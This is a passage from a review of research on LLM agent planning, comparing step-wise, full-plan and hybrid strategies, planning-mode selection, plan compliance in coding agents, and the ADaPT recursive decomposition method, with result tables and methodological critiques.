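| Fixed hybrid, with statistics | 1.01 / 2.71 | 1.09 / 2.90 | 1.06 / 2.99 |
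| Free hybrid, with statistics | 1.32 / 2.48 | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.39 / 2.50 |

Every hybrid planner failed less often than the aggressive planner and more often than the conservative one. With statistics, the fixed hybrid had about 30% fewer failures than the aggressive planner and made 0.24 to 0.39 more calls.

The free hybrid made fewer calls than the aggressive planner in four of the six comparisons, but never by more than 0.12. Differences that small are probably noise, because the fixed hybrid averaged 4.22, 3.74 and 4.03 calls in three runs under identical conditions, with DeepSeek and no statistics.

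With statistics, the free hybrid behaved almost like an aggressive planner. DeepSeek's and Qwen's free hybrids made over a third fewer calls with statistics than without, but failed more often. The models apparently guessed more when they had statistics to base their guesses on.

Choosing one of the two pure strategies at random for each problem would also give an average between the two extremes, so an intermediate result doesn't show that combining them adds anything. Over DeepSeek's three runs, the aggressive planner with statistics averaged 1.40 failures and 2.40 calls, and the conservative planner averaged 0.01 and 4.28. A random mixture weighted to match the fixed hybrid's average of 1.05 failures would make about 2.87 calls, and the hybrid made 2.78. In the single runs with the other models, the hybrid's advantage over such a mixture was somewhat larger, at about 0.2 calls for Gemini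 and 0.3 for Qwen. The fixed hybrid therefore seems to gain a little from switching within a problem, but a random mixture would produce most of its intermediate result.

Formalizers did worse as hybrids:

| Formalizer | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.59 / 5.84 | 0.29 / 4.91 | 0.32 / 4.68 |
| Aggressive | 3.11 / 4.20 | 2.89 / 3.90 | 2.88 / 4.46 |
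| Fixed hybrid | 3.68 / 6.31 | 2.34 / 4.98 | 2.59 / 5.58 |
| Free hybrid | 3.30 / 4.60 | 2.70 / 3.70 | 2.85 / 4.70 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 2.03 / 3.10 | 2.11 / 3.11 | 2.10 / 3.59 |
| Fixed hybrid, with statistics | 2.24 / 4.23 | 1.82 / 4.14 | 1.36 / 3.97 |
| Free hybrid, with statistics | 1.94 / 3.11 | 2.26 / 3.26 | 1.93 / 3.83 |

Huang and colleagues point out that, with statistics, DeepSeek's fixed hybrid and Gemini's free hybrid failed more often than both extremes. The table shows that both of DeepSeek's hybrids also did so without statistics. Without statistics, the fixed hybrid also made more calls than either extreme with all three models, although the difference for Gemini was only 0.07. Qwen's formalizers solved 70% to 76% of the problems, depending on the strategy, while those of the other two models always solved at least 94%.

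DeepSeek often left the agent's old location in the problem file, so the planning program worked out a route from a room the agent had already left. This error caused 1.52 of the conservative formalizer's 1.59 failures per problem, and the fixed hybrid made it much more often. The fixed hybrid failed more than both extremes in all three DeepSeek runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gong and colleagues saw a related error in PDDLego+, where the model overwrote the problem file and lost rooms it had recorded.

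Gemini's free hybrid made the same kinds of error as its aggressive formalizer, including inventing connections from the statistics. It averaged only 0.15 more failures than the aggressive formalizer in a single run, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Trusting the supplied statistics

Huang and colleagues conclude that aggressive formalizers treat the supplied statistics almost as facts. When the models had the statistics, more of their guessed connections came from the list, and they used the more likely connections more often.

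Much of this behaviour is reasonable. The PDDL files cannot record an 86% chance, so the model must either include a connection or leave it out, and including a likely one is the better choice. The statistics reduced failures from wrong guesses by 42–46%. However, Gemini sometimes put a likely connection back into the file after observing that it was absent, which is a clearer sign of over-reliance. Its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem with the statistics. The other two models showed no such increase.

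The way a prompt presents evidence can also change how firmly a model holds to it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models evidence about a biased coin and measured how far new tosses shifted their estimates. Depending on the question, Qwen3.8-27B, which Huang and colleagues also used, treated a summary of 64 tosses as if it were 107 or 151 tosses, and the same tosses listed one by one as if they were only 28 or 38. When Qwen and two other models wrote out the counts in their reasoning before answering, they treated both forms of evidence as equivalent to between 58 and 67 tosses. An agent that reasons explicitly about its statistics might therefore weigh them better, though a coin's bias is simpler than a map.

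Huang and colleagues did not test inaccurate statistics, but Sun and Zhang (2026) tested inaccurate maps in *When Memory Lies*. Their agents crossed a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of which were deadly holes. At every step, each agent received a text description of the whole lake in its current state. Some agents also received a record of each square from before part of the lake had changed. When the changes were clustered, about 14% of the record was wrong.

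| Model | Deaths without the old record | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% |

These agents chose one action at a time and had the correct information available, so frequent observation did not protect them from a bad map. Before the agent set off, checking the record against the current lake and deleting contradicted entries reduced GPT-4o's death rate to 31.6%.

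Both step-wise agents and agents that repair a full plan can fail when their assumptions about how actions work are wrong. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) had agents control a simulated robot arm that added the same unannounced offset to every commanded movement. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct's success rate fell from 48% to 2%. LLM3, which writes a full plan and revises it after failures, fell from 100% to 6% in the better of its two versions. Fang and Ke's own agent, InfoSeeker, made test movements to find out how the arm behaved before planning the task, and succeeded 80% of the time.

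With GPT-4o, InfoSeeker reached only 22%, compared with 12% for LLM3, so prompting a model to run tests does not guarantee that it will draw the right conclusion. But the experiment shows a weakness in any hybrid that replans only after failures, because a new plan based on the same wrong assumption will probably fail in the same way.

### Gaps in the comparison

Huang and colleagues calculated their statistics from the same 100 maps they used for testing, so the statistics were exactly right on average. Real background knowledge is less reliable, so aggressive planning would probably have a smaller advantage in practice. A rejected move in Coin Collector also leaves the agent where it was, so the experiment counts failures, but they cause no lasting damage.

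Huang and colleagues tested the hybrids only on Coin Collector, and both environments are artificial. Coin Collector is also easy. A simple search program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room solved all 100 problems, which leaves little room for a hybrid to improve the success rate. No problem needed more than six moves, and only 15 needed more than four. The researchers repeated the Coin Collector experiments three times with DeepSeek but ran them only once with Gemini and Qwen.

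The paper presents the hybrids as adjustable, but it reports only one setting and does not state how many failures make the fixed hybrid switch. Varying that number would show whether an operator can choose how to balance failures against calls. It might also show whether switching early avoids most of the failures while keeping most of the reduction in calls.

The design also leaves out an agent that uses the statistics to decide where to explore but moves only through connections it has observed. Because only aggressive agents and hybrids received the statistics, the experiment cannot separate the value of the information from the value of committing to a long plan. A cautious agent with the statistics might need fewer calls than the conservative planner and still almost never fail, which would make it a stronger baseline for the hybrids than either the aggressive or the conservative agents.

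## Experiments that assign a planning mode to each task

The experiments described so far apply one planning strategy to every task. A system could instead choose a strategy for each task, writing a full plan for some and working through others step by step. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, estimated the potential gain from this choice by running every task in four benchmarks under each of four planning modes. Choosing the best mode for each task in hindsight beat the best single mode by about 11 percentage points on average. Almost all of this gain disappeared when the single mode had three attempts at each task.

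### No plan, a fixed plan and a revised plan

The benchmarks were ALFWorld (134 household tasks), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), SWE-bench Verified (500 reported bugs in real software projects) and WebArena (204 tasks on sites such as online shops and GitLab). The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

In the "predefined" mode, the model writes a complete list of subtasks before acting and never changes it. In the "sequential" mode, it writes a shorter list, and after each subtask another model call keeps the remaining list, revises it or ends the run. In the "hierarchical" mode, the model lists broad subgoals for the whole task, then breaks each one into actions when the agent reaches it. In the "search" mode, the model writes up to four competing plans, the agent runs each from a fresh start, and the model, without seeing the correct answer, judges which attempt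 went best. The researchers also ran a plain ReAct agent with no written plan.

In this comparison of the pure strategies with a hybrid, ReAct is the step-wise agent, the agent with a fixed plan is the full-horizon one, and the agent that revises its plan is the hybrid. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation, usually over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Hierarchy | Search |
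|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 ± 1.2 | 55.6 ± 0.8 | 63.3 ± 2.0 | 84.0 ± 0.9 | 91.8 ± 2.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 ± 0.7 | 55.0 ± 2.3 | 66.2 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 3.7 | 79.6 ± 0.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 ± 4.0 | 51.5 ± 1.6 | 55.0 ± 1.4 | 60.0 ± 1.3 | 49.5 ± 5.8 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 5.8 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 5.3 ± 0.5 | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 5.7 ± 0.6 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 0.1 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 5.2 ± 0.1 |
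| Mind2Web, Gemma | 5.1 ± 0.2 | 14.7 ± 0.5 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 8.6 ± 0.6 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 ± 1.0 | 37.2 ± 3.0 | 39.5 ± 1.0 | 44.2 ± 2.4 | 40.0 ± 1.8 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 ± 3.4 | 30.3 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 2.9 | 33.0 ± 1.1 | 29.6 ± 4.0 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7 ± 3.0 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 17.0 ± 1.9 | 29.0 ± 1.5 | 21.1 ± 2.4 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 ± 0.0 | 37.2 ± 3.1 | 38.9 ± 2.6 | 53.7 ± 1.4 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |
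| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 ± 0.9 | 36.4 ± 0.9 | 31.5 ± 0.9 | 39.5 ± 9.9 | 57.7 ± 2.6 |
| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8 ± 2.3 | 29.0 ± 0.5 | 36.4 ± 1.9 | 37.8 ± 1.1 | 30.6 ± 3.3 |

Among the first three columns, the revised plan has the highest average in five of the 12 rows, the fixed plan in four and ReAct in three. The revised plan's lead is clear with DeepSeek and Qwen on ALFWorld, borderline with Gemma on ALFWorld (3.5 points) and WebArena (4.6 points), and within the noise with DeepSeek on SWE-bench (1.1 points). The fixed plan has clear leads with Gemma on Mind2Web and with Qwen and Gemma on SWE-bench. ReAct has a clear lead with DeepSeek on WebArena, and its two leads on Mind2Web are both under one point.

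Averaged over all 12 rows, the hybrid solved 32.6% of tasks, the fixed plan 31.7% and ReAct 25.3%. Without ALFWorld, the fixed plan did best with 24.2%, followed by the hybrid with 23.0% and ReAct with 21.6%. The hybrid's overall lead over the fixed plan therefore comes entirely from ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know where objects are. That fits the argument that revision helps most when facts are hidden.

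On SWE-bench, the researchers blocked the agents from running tests. An agent could read and edit code but couldn't find out whether an edit worked, so it had much less reason to change its plan. If agents could run tests, one might expect revision to help most on this benchmark, since programmers usually learn a lot from running their code.

The hierarchical mode is also a hybrid, because its first list covers the whole task and the agent fills in the details later using earlier results. It beat ReAct, the fixed plan and the revised plan in nine of the 12 rows and lost to all three on Mind2Web with DeepSeek and Qwen. Its advantage comes partly from extra computation, since the hierarchical and search modes generally use more tokens and model calls than the others.

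Search also makes about 3.35 attempts at each task on average, so Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose one attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's ReAct score from 44.0% to 52.6%, still far below the 91.8% for search. On SWE-bench, the repeated ReAct runs did slightly better than search with both models tested. Extra attempts therefore explain only part of search's success on household tasks, but may explain all of it on software bugs.

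### How closely the executors kept the strategies apart

The executor can depart from the fixed plan, which is a list of short instructions in ordinary language, such as "locate the mug". The executor is a model that carries out each instruction by choosing actions one at a time and reading every result. Its prompt presents each instruction as a hint to ignore if the task requires something else.

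In the SWE-bench run that the researchers analysed for plan completion, DeepSeek completed an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 planned subtasks and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. Yet it fixed an average of 37.2% of the bugs in this mode, so it must have left part of the plan undone in most of its successes. A ReWOO agent can't depart from its plan in this way, because it runs a fixed sequence of tool calls without consulting the model.

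All the agents in the table read the result of every action as they go. The comparison between fixed and revised plans therefore tests whether rewriting the list of subtasks helps, not whether an agent needs to read each result. Otani and colleagues ran a different experiment, in which an agent that read every result and one that replanned only after failures had roughly equal accuracy.

The modes also differ in ways unrelated to planning. The fixed-plan prompt specifies two to eight subtasks, and the revised-plan prompt specifies two to five. The executor prompts for the fixed plan, hierarchy and search let the model ignore an instruction that doesn't suit the task, but the one for the revised plan does not. The harness also forces a tool call in an executor's first turns. A mode that starts a new executor for each subtask may trigger this rule repeatedly, while a ReAct run triggers it only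 at the start. This may partly explain why Gemma solved 11.2% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct and more than 50% with either kind of plan.

Handing a plan to an ordinary ReAct agent made little difference on average. In a separate condition, the model chose a mode and wrote a plan, which a ReAct agent then received as part of its input. Compared with ReAct alone, success rose in six of the 12 combinations and fell in the other six, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The paper's headline improvement on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92, compares this condition with search, so it includes the benefit of several attempts.

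### The oracle ceiling

Oota and colleagues recorded the results as a grid. The entry m(i, p) is 1 if mode p solved task i and 0 if it did not. With N tasks, the best single mode achieves

S* = maxₚ (1/N) Σᵢ m(i, p)

and the oracle ceiling, the success rate if the best mode were always picked with hindsight, is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ m(i, p)

The difference between them overstates what a perfect selector could gain, because language-model agents are partly random. An agent that fails a task once may solve it on a second attempt in the same mode, so the ceiling includes tasks solved by luck rather than by choosing the better mode.

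Chance alone can put the ceiling for mode selection far above the score of the best single mode. Suppose four modes each solve every task with probability 0.5, independently of one another. The best single mode solves about 50% of tasks, but at least one of the four succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. No selector could gain any of those 44 points, because no mode suits any task better than another. Running one mode three times would similarly produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks.

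The retry-matched control therefore gives the best single mode repeated attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds:

| Benchmark and model | Best single mode | One attempt | Oracle ceiling | Three attempts | Ceiling minus three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | Search | 91.8% | 95.3% | 97.8% | −2.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | Search | 79.6% | 92.5% | 94.0% | −1.5 |
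| ALFWorld, Gemma | Hierarchy | 60.0% | 84.1% | 81.3% | +2.7 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | Search | 5.7% | 9.7% | 8.3% | +1.4 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | Search | 5.3% | 8.4% | 8.3% | +0.1 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | Fixed plan | 14.7% | 28.3% | 29.2% | −1.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | Hierarchy | 44.2% | 55.2% | 53.8% | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | Hierarchy | 33.0% | 44.5% | 44.9% | −0.4 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | Search | 58.0% | 73.6% | 74.4% | −0.9 |
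| WebArena, Qwen | Search | 57.8% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 0.0 |

The ceiling is 3 to 24 points above a single attempt by the best mode. Compared with three attempts by that mode, it ranges from 2.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher, and the average difference is almost exactly zero.

The ceiling and the control use different numbers of attempts. The ceiling uses one run of each of the four modes, and the control uses three runs of one mode. In six of the ten rows, that mode is search. Each search run contains three or four attempts, so the control gets about ten attempts and the ceiling about six, which favours the control. In the other four rows, the ceiling has more attempts than the control, but its remaining advantage still averages only 0.7 points, so the conclusion does not depend on search.

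Trying different modes in turn would have worked about as well as repeating the best one. Both approaches need a reliable sign that an attempt has failed and a way to start again, which an agent that has already sent an email or changed a customer's order may not have.

The control tests only the choice of one mode for a whole task. It doesn't test an agent that starts with a full plan and switches to step-wise planning partway through, which Oota and colleagues leave to future work. The ceiling also excludes ReAct, so it doesn't measure what a selector could gain by sometimes choosing no plan.

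### Models choosing their own mode

The system would have to identify the right mode before starting to get even a small gain from selection. Oota and colleagues described the task and the four modes to each model and asked it to choose a mode. They could then look up that mode's result in the grid without running the task again.

Letting a model choose the planning mode for each task usually worked less well than using the best single mode every time. With DeepSeek choosing, the agent solved 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 46.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 91.8% and 58.0% for search alone. Having DeepSeek reason before choosing lowered its scores to 65.6% and 38.4%.

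A model that favoured the wrong mode overall might still have matched modes to tasks to some extent. To test for this, the researchers compared each model with a task-blind policy that used each mode as often as the model did but assigned modes to tasks at random. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, the models' own choices scored between 2.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher than this policy. None of the differences was statistically significant.

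The test left out Gemma on WebArena, which may be an exception. The paper states that the models' choices did worse than the best single mode in every combination, but it reports a success rate of 43.2% for Gemma's choices and 37.8% for its best single mode. A policy that chooses modes without regard to the task has an expected success rate that averages those of the modes it uses, so it could not exceed 37.8%. If the 43.2% is correct, Gemma must have matched modes to tasks on WebArena, and this combination should have been tested too.

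Examples improved the models' choices in most settings. Each prompt included eight example tasks, two for each of the four modes, that only that mode had solved in both of two runs. The largest gain was for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, which rose from 65.6% to 81.2% when the model reasoned before choosing. The largest gains on the other benchmarks were 5.4 points on WebArena, 2.7 on SWE-bench and 1.8 on Mind2Web (measured on individual steps). Even with the examples, DeepSeek would have done better on ALFWorld by always choosing search. The examples may have changed which modes a model preferred overall without helping it distinguish between tasks, and the paper notes that they rarely improved task-specific choice.

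*When Learned Context Planning Fails to Beat Strong Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar gap between hindsight and practice for questions about long texts. Choosing the better of two methods for each question in hindsight raised accuracy by 10.3 points, while a router that chose by subject area raised it by 0.2 points, or one more question answered correctly.

### Select-Then-Decompose

An earlier study, *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion about selection. It compared ReAct with methods that divide a problem into subtasks before solving any of them, using GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, programming, creative writing and reading comprehension. The agents had no tools, so a ReAct "action" was just more reasoning by the model.

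ReAct and a method that wrote a linear plan first performed about equally overall, averaging 67.3 and 67.8 across the six sets of tasks over five runs. A version that arranged the plan as a graph, with independent subtasks side by side, averaged 69.4. ReAct led the linear planner by 7.4 points on programming but trailed it by 7.5 points on difficult mathematics and 9.8 on HotpotQA. The agents never ran their code, so feedback from execution can't explain ReAct's lead on programming.

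Select-Then-Decompose prompts a model to judge whether a question calls for strict logic, repeated correction or broad exploration. The model then picks one of six methods: ReAct, the two kinds of planning in advance, and three methods that answer in a single model call. A validator, also a language model, then rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, starting with a direct answer and moving on to methods that use more computation if necessary.

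The table gives each method's score and its average number of tokens per question:

| Task | ReAct | Linear plan first | Graph plan first | Select-Then-Decompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 91.7 / 2,700 | 92.3 / 2,443 | 90.7 / 1,943 | 93.6 / 517 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 44.8 / 5,866 | 52.1 / 10,521 | 48.1 / 4,330 | 52.4 / 2,560 |
| HumanEval, programming | 90.1 / 3,422 | 83.2 / 7,887 | 84.0 / 3,857 | 88.5 / 846 |
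| Writing with 5 trivia answers | 62.0 / 3,552 | 62.8 / 8,630 | 64.6 / 3,432 | 59.2 / 2,903 |
| Writing with 10 trivia answers | 63.0 / 4,966 | 54.2 / 18,784 | 64.1 / 6,596 | 55.7 / 1,462 |
| HotpotQA, reading comprehension | 53.5 / 5,181 | 63.2 / 8,255 | 65.5 / 6,600 | 65.3 / 1,640 |

Select-Then-Decompose mainly reduced token use. It averaged 69.1 over the six sets, compared with 69.5 for always planning a graph first, but used about 1,650 tokens per question instead of 4,460. It had the highest score only on the two mathematics sets, by less than half a point over the next best method. On the writing tasks, it scored 5 to 8 points below the graph planner.

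Much of the saving came from avoiding elaborate planning. About 85% of the final answers came from methods that use a single model call. The system therefore mainly learned when a question needs neither full-horizon nor step-wise planning, and learned little about when to use each.

On HumanEval, Liu and colleagues also replaced the selector with a random first choice. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 87.2%, and token use more than tripled. Removing the validator lowered accuracy further, to 86.0%. These differences are small, and the versions may not have answered the same questions, because the full system's score matches 116 correct answers out of 131, while the other two match 143 and 141 out of 164.

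### Why the two studies disagree about selection

The selectors in the two studies had to make different distinctions. Select-Then-Decompose tested its selector on mathematics problems, programming exercises and stories, with a prompt containing rules drawn from earlier results on the same benchmarks. A system can do fairly well on such a mix by recognising the type of task. Oota and colleagues compared choices within each benchmark, so a selector that always chose search for household tasks would have scored well but shown no advantage over their task-blind policy.

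The available methods also differed more in token use in the earlier study. A direct answer to an easy question can use a tenth of the tokens of a plan and be just as accurate, so even a rough judgement of difficulty saves many tokens. The four modes of Oota and colleagues all involve planning and several model calls, and their test of selection measured only success.

The timing of the choice probably matters too. A mathematics question contains everything the selector needs, but the description of an ALFWorld task does not include details such as whether the mug is on the nearest table or in the last cupboard. A selector that must choose before the agent explores may lack the information to choose well, however capable the model is.

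Select-Then-Decompose also makes further attempts when its validator rejects an answer, and the study has no control that allows the same number of attempts. Its accuracy gains could come partly from those extra attempts. They are less likely to explain its token savings, because extra attempts use more tokens.

### How often agents keep to their plans

A plan can only help an agent that pays attention to it, so Oota and colleagues checked whether the ReAct agents given a plan in their input followed it. A program matched each step of the plan with the agent's actions. It counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check appeared in the right order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

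On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives the lower end as 22%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Longer plans fared much worse, as the ranges across the three models show:

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
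| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |

Some of this decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps to keep. If an agent had the same chance of keeping each step, doubling the plan's length would square the chance of keeping all of it, so 40% would become 16%. On ALFWorld the rate fell much further, to about 1% or less. The 24-action limit may have contributed, because an agent with a long plan has fewer actions left for detours.

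The measure is also rough. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only 71% of the time. After correcting for chance, the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake. If the plan says to take a tomato from the fridge and the fridge is empty, the agent should look elsewhere.

Plan quality scores were poor predictors of task success. Another language model scored the plans from 0 to 3, using a rubric based on *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, plans in the revised-plan mode averaged 2.84 and succeeded in about 64% of tasks, while plans in the search mode averaged 2.53 and succeeded in about 91%. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.18.

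### Coding agents and the plans in their instructions

Developers often write the plan themselves and put it in the agent's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of the software bug-fixing system SWE-agent with four models. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code, and check the fix.

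They measured compliance by combining three scores:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the share that first occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63. Compliance values are much higher than those from the all-or-nothing test of Oota and colleagues because this measure gives partial credit and the plan has only four broad phases.

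With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than unsuccessful ones, but this was not true of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was less likely to fix. Comparing successful and unsuccessful runs therefore can't show by itself whether following the plan helped.

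Changing the instructions gives better evidence. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which followed much of the same procedure even without instructions, presumably because of their training. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely. A plan can evidently influence an agent that doesn't fully follow it.

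An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the instructions, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less often than with no plan, and their success rates fell. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because it also began producing badly formatted tool calls, in 349 of the 497 tasks. Adding an early phase for running existing tests also hurt DeepSeek-V3, which did not usually run them.

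The agents sometimes did better without a plan. With the standard plan, some wrote a faulty test for the bug and then spent the run trying to pass it, while the same model without the plan skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen some of these fixes during training. When they compared only tasks with consistent results under the standard plan, each model could solve between 4 and 16 tasks only without it.

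Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all the models, and the improvement remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. The reminders contained no new plan, so the gain came from repeating the existing one. Some of the benefit reported for periodic replanning in other experiments could have the same cause, since each replan also puts a plan back at the end of the model's input.

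On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. That result comes from only 31 tasks, which the researchers selected because at least one model could solve them. Coding agents' compliance with written instructions in general is similarly mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from software projects against the changes agents made and found an average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never.

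Training can make a model better at using a plan. In *HiPER* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8.3% of ALFWorld tasks with a ReAct prompt and 2.9% with a prompt to plan and then execute. After reinforcement learning with standard PPO, the planning version was 13.1 points ahead. Liu and colleagues recommend training agents to follow plans but advise against rewarding strict compliance, because an agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its instructions. They suggest monitoring compliance during a run and responding to harmful departures with a reminder or a revised plan.

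## Systems that split a task further only when a step proves too hard

A system that picks a planning mode before it starts has to predict which tasks will be difficult. It could instead start work and plan in more detail only when a step proves too hard. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) separates working out which intermediate results a task needs from judging how much work an executor can handle without further division. An agent can judge how much the executor can handle much better once the executor has tried a step and failed.

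### Planning after a failed attempt

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, built an early system of this kind. Its executor is a ReAct agent, and its planner is a separate prompt that asks a language model for a short list of subtasks. The planner joins the subtasks with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if they are alternatives. The whole method is a short recursive program:

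```
solve(task, depth):
    if depth > maximum depth: return failure
    run the executor on the task
    if the executor reports success: return success
    ask the planner for subtasks joined by AND or OR
    run solve(subtask, depth + 1) on the subtasks
    combine their results using AND or OR
```

ADaPT starts step by step and plans only after a failure, although Otani and colleagues describe it as starting from a global plan. Plan-and-Act, by contrast, writes a high-level plan before doing anything.

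Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The executor first attempts the whole task and gives up. The planner then writes three subtasks joined by AND: find and take a mug, clean it in the sink, and put it on the desk. The executor fails to find a mug, so the planner splits that subtask into three alternatives joined by OR: look on the countertop, in the cabinet or in the drawer. If the mug is in the cabinet, the executor fails at the countertop, succeeds at the cabinet and never tries the drawer. It then cleans the mug and puts it on the desk without further planning. In total, the task takes two planner calls and six executor runs, each of up to 20 steps.

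The main tests used GPT-3.5. Besides ALFWorld and the online shop WebShop, they included TextCraft, which the researchers created and which requires the agent to make Minecraft items whose ingredients it may also have to make. Reflexion, one of the alternatives, writes notes on a failed attempt and then repeats the whole task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
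|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Fixed plan, then execute | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| ReAct with retries | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

ADaPT's lead was largest on tasks with several levels. On TextCraft items with two levels of recipes, ADaPT succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for ReAct. With three levels, the rates were 38.7% and 1.8%.

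ADaPT's often-quoted 27-point gain on WebShop is over the fixed plan, a very weak baseline. A simple program that typed the customer's request into the search box and bought the first product succeeded 24% of the time. ADaPT gained 12 points over ReAct.

### Extra attempts and extra examples

ADaPT tries the whole task, then its parts, then parts of those parts, so it gets more chances than a single ReAct run. The comparison with retries was meant to account for this, like the retry-matched control of Oota and colleagues. Retries closed only 4.5 points of the 28.3-point gap on ALFWorld, even though Prasad and colleagues found that retrying used about as many model calls as ADaPT.

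However, retries scored below plain ReAct on WebShop and TextCraft, even though the researchers kept the best of several attempts at each task, which should never do worse than the first attempt alone. This is probably because plain ReAct had three times the usual step limit for its one attempt, while each retry had only the usual limit. The control therefore makes it unlikely that repetition explains the whole gain, but it doesn't measure the effect of repetition precisely.

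The planner's prompt also contains information that the executor's prompt lacks. On ALFWorld, the executor's prompt demonstrates simple skills, such as taking or cleaning an object, and two complete tasks. The simple skills do not include finding an object, which the planner's six worked examples cover. When the researchers removed the two complete tasks from the executor's prompt, ReAct solved 3.3% of a development set and ADaPT solved 41.7%. Some of that difference must come from the planner's examples.

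The fixed plan provides a partial check, because it contained much the same advice. For the mug, it listed the countertop, cabinet and drawer as alternatives from the start, but it still did no better than ReAct on ALFWorld. With a stronger executor, whose examples matched each type of task, the fixed plan reached 63.4%, compared with 56.7% for ReAct and 79.8% for ADaPT. The study did not test a fixed plan that retried each failed step and used as many model calls as ADaPT. That comparison would separate the benefit of splitting a hard step from the benefit of trying it again.

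ADaPT also relies on the executor to recognise failure. On ALFWorld and TextCraft, the executor overestimated its success only slightly. On WebShop, its estimate was more than 30 points too high, because a product can match some of a customer's requirements and miss others. When the executor judged a wrong purchase to be correct, ADaPT stopped without calling the planner. A trigger based on the model's own judgement can therefore miss silent errors, as a trigger based on error messages does.

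### Later tests on longer tasks

ADaPT was still a standard baseline in April 2026, when *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) used it on the same three benchmarks. But ADaPT's original results come from models that are now far out of date. A plain ReAct agent with GPT-4o solved 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks, well above ADaPT's score with GPT-3.5.

That newer ReAct result comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, who also adapted ADaPT to Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. Its recipes need at least 10 to 82 actions. In the synchronous version, each action finishes immediately. In the asynchronous version, cooking takes time, and a good agent does something else while it waits. Each method made a single attempt at each task, so no method benefited from restarting a task:

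| Benchmark | Whole plan, never revised | ReAct | ADaPT | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
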